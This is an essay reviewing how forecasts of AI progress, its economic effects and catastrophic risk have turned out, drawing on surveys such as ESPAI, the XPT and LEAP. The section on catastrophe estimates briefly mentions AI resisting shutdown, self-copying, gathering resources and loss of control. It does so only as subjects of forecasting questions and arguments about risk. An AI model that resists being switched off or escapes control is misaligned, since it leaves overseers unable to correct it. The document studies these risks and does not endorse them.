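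Members of the public forecast less accurately than either group. In the XPT, a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3%. On FrontierMath, the public's forecast of 50% for 2030 was much further off than the experts' 75%. So expertise, or at least an interest in the subject, improves forecasts, even though every group underestimated AI. Taking the median of the XPT forecasts also improved accuracy, by about one standard deviation over the typical individual.

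Individual XPT participants did not forecast better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the 38 questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that hardly move, which favored the no-change rule. That rule would have done very badly on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that one should forecast AI by assuming no change.

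Extending the trend has worked better for AI, with one awkward problem, which FrontierMath illustrates. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100%. Todd admits that he hadn't appreciated this, and that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. It helps to convert each score p into odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If progress is steady, the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each year. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% at launch to 40.7% a year later, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of 34. Nine more months at that rate would multiply the odds by another 14, to 9.6, which is a score of about 90%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, so this extrapolation gives a far better forecast than any of LEAP's groups did.

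But OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 within weeks of the launch. A forecaster could just as reasonably have started the trend line there, found that the odds had only doubled in a year, and forecast about 55% for September. Forecasting from a trend line still requires judgement about where to start it.

Trend-followers also did well at predicting AI's progress in forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, admits thinking a year earlier that AI was nowhere near human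 performance.

### Correcting for the error

Since 2021, forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. This is true of Steinhardt's contest on mathematics and general knowledge, the XPT, the 2022 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI and most of LEAP's resolved questions. An obvious remedy is to assume an earlier date than the next panel of researchers forecasts.

Shortening researchers' forecasts is probably wise for benchmarks a year or two away, but it's hard to say by how much. Researchers expected AI to take thirty years to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it took less than two, so their estimate was about 17 times too long. The AI Digest's forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath needed no correction, and its forecast for SWE-bench overestimated progress. Forecasts about robots and games may also overestimate progress. The 2016 panel expected machines to fold laundry as well as the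 best humans by 2021, but they still couldn't in 2023.

Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. Todd says that he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Adjusting those later forecasts for his earlier pessimism would have made them worse. LEAP's median expert, however, was still extending the slow trend in April 2026.

The run of low forecasts since 2021 is also weaker evidence of a lasting bias than its length suggests, because the same burst of progress caused most of the misses. Simon made his forecast after a decade in which computers had learned to prove theorems and play draughts, but progress then slowed. Progress sped up after the 2006 Dartmouth meeting, whose participants had lived through two collapses in funding. In both cases, researchers seem to have expected the future to resemble the recent past. If that is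 the error, forecasts will be too late when progress is speeding up and too early when it is slowing down. To correct a forecast made in 2026, a reader would have to know whether progress is about to speed up or slow down, which is most of what the forecaster was trying to predict.

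## How forecasts of effects on work and society have turned out

Since 2021, researchers have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Their record in forecasting its effects on jobs and society is mixed, because those effects depend on much more than the technology's abilities.

### From capability to effect

Suppose an AI system can read X-rays as accurately as a doctor. A hospital will adopt it only if it costs less than the doctor time it saves, including the cost of connecting it to the hospital's other software. It also has to work on that hospital's machines and patients, not just on a test set. A regulator has to approve it, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and somebody has to be liable when it misses a tumour. Doctors have to change how they work, and they may refuse. Even if the hospital adopts the system, the number of jobs depends on demand, since doctors may order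 more scans once each one is cheaper to read.

AI researchers study few of these questions. Labour economists study how automation changes wages and employment, and economic historians study how long earlier technologies took to spread. Lawyers, sociologists and management scholars study liability, professions and organisations. Tetlock's experts showed that such training does not guarantee good predictions, but researchers in these fields at least have many past technologies to learn from.

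Each extra step makes it less likely that an effect will arrive by a given date. Say a researcher is 90% sure that AI will read scans well enough by 2030. If four more steps are needed, and each has an 80% chance of happening in time once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the effect by 2030 is

0.9 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.37

A researcher can be right about the technology and still be more likely than not to be wrong about its effect. The later steps may not be so slow, though, because regulators and hospitals would be easier to persuade if a system were cheap and much better than any doctor.

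Driverless taxis show how much these steps can matter to a forecast. They provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and LEAP asked its panel what the share would be in 2027. The median expert said 7.3%, while Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, said 2.2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he assumed the share would double every year. It would have to triple every year to reach 7.3%. Mayland thinks he gave more weight than other panellists to regulation and physical barriers, since companies have to expand city by city. In his view, AI's capabilities grow faster than people put them to use. It's too early to say whether he or the median expert was closer.

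### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His advice makes sense only if hospitals stop needing radiologists once software reads images better than they do.

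Ten years later, AI does a good deal of what Hinton expected. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue. Some also write a preliminary interpretation. Wu still wants trainees to learn to read scans themselves, because a doctor who can't read a scan won't notice when the software misreads it.

Demand for radiologists has risen by 26% since Hinton's prediction, and nearly all of them use AI daily, according to an opinion piece by Dans (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the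 San Francisco Bay Area. That figure is less relevant because technologists operate the scanners, while Hinton's advice was about the doctors who interpret the images.

AI can do more of radiologists' work while demand for radiologists grows. The hours hospitals need for reading scans equal the number of scans multiplied by the time each one takes. If AI cut the time per scan by 30% while the number of scans grew by 80%, hospitals would need 26% more hours (1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26). These figures are invented to show how the reported growth could coexist with a large saving of labour. Radiologists also do work other than reading images, such as carrying out procedures and advising other doctors. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* makes the same distinction for work in general, saying that AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs.

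According to Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Hinton has since admitted that his prediction about jobs was wrong. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his forecast about capability, but not of his advice. In the United States it takes about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so a doctor who ignored Hinton in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 and found plenty of work. Even if AI replaces radiologists in 2040, that doctor will have had nearly twenty years in a well-paid profession. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would now have fewer radiologists to meet the growing demand.

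So a leading researcher can be badly wrong about employment in a field even when the technology develops roughly as he expected. But this case, like the stories about Wright and Fermi, can't show how often that happens.

### Revenue, adoption and public concern

A few forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory had fixed dates and clear questions, so they can be scored whether or not they were memorable. Most of those in the table come from Epoch AI's scoring of the AI Digest survey for 2025, whose respondents predicted benchmark results well. The others come from LEAP, as reported by Todd.

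| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium (AI Digest) | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar risks to high (AI Digest) | 30% chance | Yes |
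| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating to medium (AI Digest) | 65% chance | Yes |
| Share of US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 (LEAP) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (LEAP superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

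The biggest surprise was revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year, from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion. Many respondents had expected it to double or triple. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, still well short of actual revenue.

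Even the AI 2027 scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks this may prove too optimistic.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public concern. They expected the share of Americans who call technology the most important problem to grow four- or fivefold, and it grew by about half. A few forecast more than 5%, because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm the public. Epoch AI concedes that this looks like technologists overestimating the importance of their own technology, as economists often accuse them of doing. But the question set a high bar, because someone can be worried about AI and still think inflation or immigration is a bigger problem.

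The forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were mediocre. All three rises happened, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge a group by, and most of the error comes from the biological rating. OpenAI's rules allowed two routes to a high rating: a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to produce anything truly new, and they seem to have been right. They didn't expect the help to beginners.

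OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, so respondents had to predict the company's conduct as well as its models' abilities. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

LEAP's forecast of AI use at work was also too low. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* describes the question as being about the share of all US work hours in which people use generative AI, as estimated by a St. Louis Fed study or a similar one. That share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so experts who forecast 4% for 2025 expected no growth. They expected growth later, forecasting 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

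So these forecasters underestimated how fast people would use and pay for AI, and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Multiplying all their forecasts by the same factor would therefore correct some and make others worse. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Revenue could exceed forecasts without a large effect on GDP because AI companies are still small compared with the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad, so getting it wrong by a factor of two would make little difference to a forecast of GDP.

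### Economists and computer scientists

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI's larger economic effects, but we can compare what technical experts and economists expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and region.

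Respondents gave an overall forecast for the economy and separate forecasts under LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, including 14% for rapid. Yet the median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year to 2030, barely above the recent 2.4%. Most official and private forecasters expected about 2%, so the economists were more optimistic, but they did not foresee an economic transformation.

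Their written reasons were mostly about what happens after AI becomes capable. The most common was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did, and can take decades to raise productivity. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Karger and colleagues combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts", so their main results don't show what AI researchers think. A shorter version of the survey that LEAP ran in February 2026 is more useful for that because it reports computer scientists separately. The table gives median answers from 54 economists and 51 computer scientists. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

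| LEAP, February 2026 | Economists | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate, 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than the economists did, but they expected it to affect the economy much more. So the two professions differed most on the economic effects, which are what economists study. The computer scientists also differed widely from one another. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their forecasts for participation in 2050 ran from 30% to 57%, compared with 47% to 60% for the economists.

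The gap with company leaders is even larger. Karger and colleagues quote Amodei's May 2025 suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists they surveyed expected 5% in 2030, and only 6% if AI progress is rapid. Even the AI experts they surveyed expected no more than 8% in 2050 under rapid progress. No group's median forecast for economic growth came near the figure of around 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

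The economists could be wrong. The survey showed them a lot of historical data, which may have moved their forecasts closer to past trends, and no economist has seen an economy in which machines do most tasks better than people. They were also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that participation would fall to 45.5% or lower by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

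### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Two people who expect different things of the economy may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what will follow from it. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely forecasts are spread. They combined every respondent's range of possible outcomes into one distribution, and then worked out how much of its variance came from each of four sources. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the shares were:

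- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI progress
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth, for a given level of AI progress
- 4.9% from each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about AI progress

Disagreement between people accounts for only 16.4% of the variance: 16.1% is disagreement about effects and 0.3% is disagreement about AI progress. About 98% of the disagreement is therefore about effects. AI experts also disagree mainly about effects, which accounts for 61.7% of the variance in their forecasts of participation in 2050, compared with 0.7% for disagreement about AI progress.

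The 0.3% doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. This makes little difference to their growth forecasts because most of them think rapid progress would make little difference to growth. Their median forecast for 2030 was 3.3% growth with rapid progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Moving from a 6.7% chance of rapid progress to a 20% chance, at the expense of moderate progress, therefore raises expected growth by

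(0.20 − 0.067) × (3.3 − 2.6) ≈ 0.09 percentage points

By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for growth under rapid AI progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same shift in probability would raise expected growth by about 3.6 percentage points. How much the speed of AI progress matters is itself a question about economics.

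The method can count a disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics, which favours this result. "Rapid" covers everything from AI that just meets the description to AI far beyond it, so two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the effect is small because respondents' written reasons described broadly similar scenarios. It could still explain some of the gap between computer scientists and economists, if computer scientists tend to imagine more powerful AI from the same description.

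### The labour market so far

As of late 2026, the overall figures look more like the economists' forecasts than Amodei's. US unemployment was 4.0% in November. But Amodei's five years run until 2030, so he hasn't been proved wrong.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Other evidence is also hard to interpret. Employment in the most exposed US sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those sectors have not fallen.

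People with a year's experience or less made up about 7% of new hires at the fifteen largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its LEAP panel expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share, while others pointed to the wider economy, so even if the forecast comes true, it won't show whether the experts were right about AI.

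Adoption is growing faster than the economists forecast. The economists in the Chicago Fed study expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030, while *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives a median forecast of 18% from its broader group of experts. The share rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in about a year. By the end of 2030, it will be almost 14% if it keeps rising by 1.6 percentage points a year, or about 30% if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Growth would have to slow for the economists' forecast to be right, though they started from a lower estimate of 3.35% for 2024.

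### How much technical knowledge helps

Some people think AI researchers are well placed to foresee social effects because they know what is coming before others do. An economist who looks only at past data can't account for a product that doesn't exist yet. Hinton did foresee that AI would read medical images, at a time when many hospitals had hardly considered it. People who expected AI to advance fast often forecast revenue more accurately than people who didn't, though their forecasts were still mostly too low.

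In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products proceed at different speeds. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads in the same way, the speed of adoption will depend mostly on organisations, laws and habits, and knowing how to train a model gives a researcher little authority on those.

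The radiology case and the economists' written reasons support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while the revenue and adoption figures show that parts of this process can go faster than almost anyone expected. But firms can buy AI and have their workers use it every day without employing fewer people, so rapid adoption doesn't show that forecasts of mass unemployment were right.

Researchers' knowledge should be most useful for predicting which tasks AI will do. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between which occupations economists expected to grow by 2030 and a standard measure of exposure to AI, which rates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time. The economists may have paid too little attention to the technology, in which case researchers could have improved their forecasts. Or they may have recognized that exposure is a poor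 guide to job losses, since a tool that halves the time a task takes can also increase demand for the people who do it. Researchers can say which tasks a model will speed up, but they need to know about prices and customers to say whether anyone will lose a job as a result.

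## Estimates of catastrophe that cannot yet be checked

Forecasters may never learn whether their estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity were accurate. If it happens, nobody will be left to check the estimates, and if it hasn't happened by 2100, someone who gave it a 5% chance can fairly say they expected that. People who want to judge these estimates have to look at how researchers arrive at them and whether they stay consistent when the question changes.

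### What ESPAI asks about extinction

Besides the question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, each ESPAI respondent gets one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the median answers to all four questions.

| Wording | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, supposing HLMI exists | 5% | 5% |
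| Extinction or similar, caused by "future AI advances" | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by "future AI advances", within 100 years | Not asked | 5% |

Every median is at least 5%, as AI Impacts says, but the answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction in that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet its median was higher. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so differences in how worried the respondents were probably don't explain this. Naming a particular cause may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

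A median of 5% also doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered the broadest of the three extinction questions in 2023, and their mean answer was 16.2%. Since half of them said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Many respondents also gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

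The median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes didn't change between 2022 and 2023, although the forecast date for HLMI did and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. DismalScientist (2024), in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, opened a betting market on whether the next median would be above 5%. One trader, apparently a bot, argued that people write 5% when they mean "small but non-negligible". If so, the median would hardly respond to evidence. But the median could also have stayed the same because the evidence was mixed. ChatGPT made powerful AI seem closer, which may have alarmed some researchers, but it also did more or less what people asked, which may have reassured others about as much.

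News reports often shorten these answers to "a 5% chance of extinction", but the questions were broader. Three include permanent disempowerment, and the fourth gives extinction only as an example. Grace considers this one of the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers worry more often about things other than extinction, so the chance they give to everyone dying may be well below 5%.

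Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. He told Scientific American that some of them require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He is right that this affects how to read the answers. Someone who sees a 50% chance that HLMI will ever be built, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is, puts the overall risk of disaster from HLMI at 2.5%. But the extinction questions don't require that assumption, and their medians are no lower than those of the questions that do.

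His broader complaint, that asking about extinction puts the idea into people's heads, has some support. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose survey had the 4% response rate, asked researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, though more named problems with controlling AI or aligning it with human aims. The rest of its title, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still think there is a 5% chance of something far worse. The answers do show that extinction isn't the first thing on most researchers' minds.

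### Prompting with small probabilities

People who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. The organisers of the XPT tested this on members of the public. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages, a drop that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

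In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the ESPAI medians have the same problem. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it's unclear what they meant if 5% meant almost nothing. And if thinking about rare events made people lower their estimates, researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower estimates than their colleagues, but their estimates are similar or somewhat higher.

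These are good replies, though the last is the weakest because people who are already worried are more likely to spend time on the subject. Grace also notes that she knows of only one such experiment, and that nobody knows which format gives better answers. The examples could easily have misled people too. Statisticians can count deaths from lightning, and mentioning them suggests that extinction by AI is a similar freak accident. Examples such as a round of Russian roulette, at one in six, might have pushed the answers up.

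The experiment therefore suggests that many people have no stable number in mind, and it is poor evidence that the real risk is one in 20 million. Researchers probably have firmer views than the public, but their median estimate doubled when the ESPAI question mentioned control.

### Experts and superforecasters

The XPT used stricter definitions than ESPAI. A catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament in 2022:

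| Caused by AI before 2100 | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The two groups argued for four months and read each other's cases, but neither was much persuaded, and the gap barely narrowed.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

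The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at essentially all economically important work. The sceptics also gave about a 30% chance that AI would lead to something terrible within the next thousand years, such as human extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, compared with about 40% for the worried group. They disagreed mainly about how quickly things could go wrong. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people would notice and react, and that a claim as drastic as extinction within a lifetime needs very strong evidence. The worried group thought that AI systems much more capable than people, with goals of their own, would be an exception to most lessons from the past.

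Researchers in general are also unsure about this speed. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone who expects this to take two years will worry much more about whether anyone could respond in time than someone who expects it to take thirty.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on how participants said they would react, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

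The XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025 didn't settle the disagreement over extinction, to which experts gave a 3% probability and superforecasters 0.38%. Experts did give more probability than superforecasters to the four AI results that happened, but those results were about how fast AI improves. People can agree that AI will surpass them at nearly all work and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred over extinction, so being right about test scores is only weak evidence of being right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

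Waiting until 2100 would hardly help show which group is right. Humanity's chance of surviving AI until then is 97% on the experts' forecast and 99.62% on the superforecasters'. Survival is therefore only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast, so it would be almost no evidence in their favour. Separating the two forecasts with any confidence would take about 100 independent centuries like this one, with about three extinctions if the experts are right and most likely none if the superforecasters are.

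### Different horizons and conditions

By autumn 2026, some people working on AI were giving much higher figures than the median ESPAI respondent. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment methods at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

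It would be a mistake to put these figures in order from 10% to 70% and take an average. Irving's statement had no time limit. Williams was talking about the next three years, and only about a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, so if he thinks such a world has a 50% chance, his figure could mean an overall risk of as little as 35%. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, and a risk of 10% every decade would add up to 65% over a century:

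1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come in the next few years, in which case his figure for the century would be much lower.

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe also dislike these estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a single probability mixes up two very different beliefs. One person may say 50% because they think nobody can prevent a disaster, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't bother. If listeners mistake the second belief for the first, they may give up on preventing something preventable. A high estimate can also prompt people to prevent the disaster, and nobody could tell afterwards whether it had been a bad forecast or a useful warning.

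Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This claim is easier to use as evidence because outsiders can ask the company to show its plan, and other researchers can judge whether it would work. An insider is also much better placed to report on the company's plans than to say whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or 15%.

### Why researchers differ

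Researchers may disagree about catastrophic risk because some have never come across the arguments for it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people working in AI or AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Most respondents saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

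Ignorance could make people complacent, but worry could just as easily lead people to learn the vocabulary. Someone who finds the subject implausible has little reason to read about it. Also, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, which is a small group to generalise from.

Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity explains only part of the disagreement. In ESPAI, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study read the arguments for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates.

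Professional habits may also affect these estimates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an event in October 2026 where academic AI researchers met people from the AI safety community. Some of the discussion was about how to stop a future AI from taking over much of the universe with space probes. Academics have traditionally avoided such speculation and stressed results they could demonstrate, because extravagant promises had damaged the field's reputation before the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. A researcher trained this way may give a low probability of catastrophe, or refuse to give one, because they feel that serious scientists don't discuss such things.

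Selection has the opposite effect on groups that gather because of the subject. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of ESPAI's extinction question, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

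### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that forecasters can normally justify a probability in one of three ways. An insurer can look at how many similar drivers had accidents last year. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Without past cases or a good theory, people can still rely on the judgement of a forecaster who has been right often enough before. For extinction by AI, there is no suitable set of past cases, no accepted theory, and no track record.

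The usual answer to the last point is that superforecasters do have a track record. But they earned it on elections and wars, where probabilities are often somewhere between 10% and 90%, and scoring rules barely punish mistakes about rare events. If the true chance of something is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected Brier score gets worse by only

(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

although the estimate is ten times too high. Forecasters could make this error for years without anyone noticing, including themselves.

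Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how far apart the XPT forecasts were. The estimate of an expert at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. This comparison overstates the gap between the groups because it takes the high end of one and the low end of the other. Their medians differ by a factor of eight. But it fairly describes the range of answers a minister would hear from consulting a few well-qualified people.

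Studies that look more systematic also rely on estimates that cannot yet be checked. In the study that MIT Sloan describes, 272 experts assessed AI risks by the Delphi method, in which participants give their estimates, see what others said and why, and then revise. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they judged 5 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe even if the world adopted practical safeguards over the next five years. Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the researchers, said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. This is true, but aviation regulators can count crashes, whereas the AI figures are experts' judgements. Seeing one another's answers can lead experts to agree without making them right. The study also counted great financial damage and authoritarian takeover as catastrophes, so its figures do not directly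 measure the risk of extinction.

Grace accepts that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts and recommends treating them as rough estimates. One of her two reasons for collecting them anyway is that people used to say nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. The evidence for this is very strong. Non-response can distort a median, but about 1,000 respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if all of the roughly 17,000 researchers who didn't reply had thought the risk was zero, those respondents would still be one in twenty of everyone AI Impacts contacted.

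Her other reason is that governments can't avoid guessing. When they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it, they act on some view of how dangerous it is, even if they never write down a number. Suppose a safety measure would cost the United States $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US regulators use, the measure pays for itself if the risk is above

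$10 billion / (0.1 × 340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.003%

or about one in 34,000. Experts and superforecasters could therefore agree on this measure without settling their argument, because 3% and 0.38% are both far above the threshold. A much more drastic policy, such as a long halt to AI development that cost $50 trillion and removed half of the risk, would pay for itself only above about 2.9%. The experts' figure would just about justify it, while the superforecasters' figure wouldn't come close.

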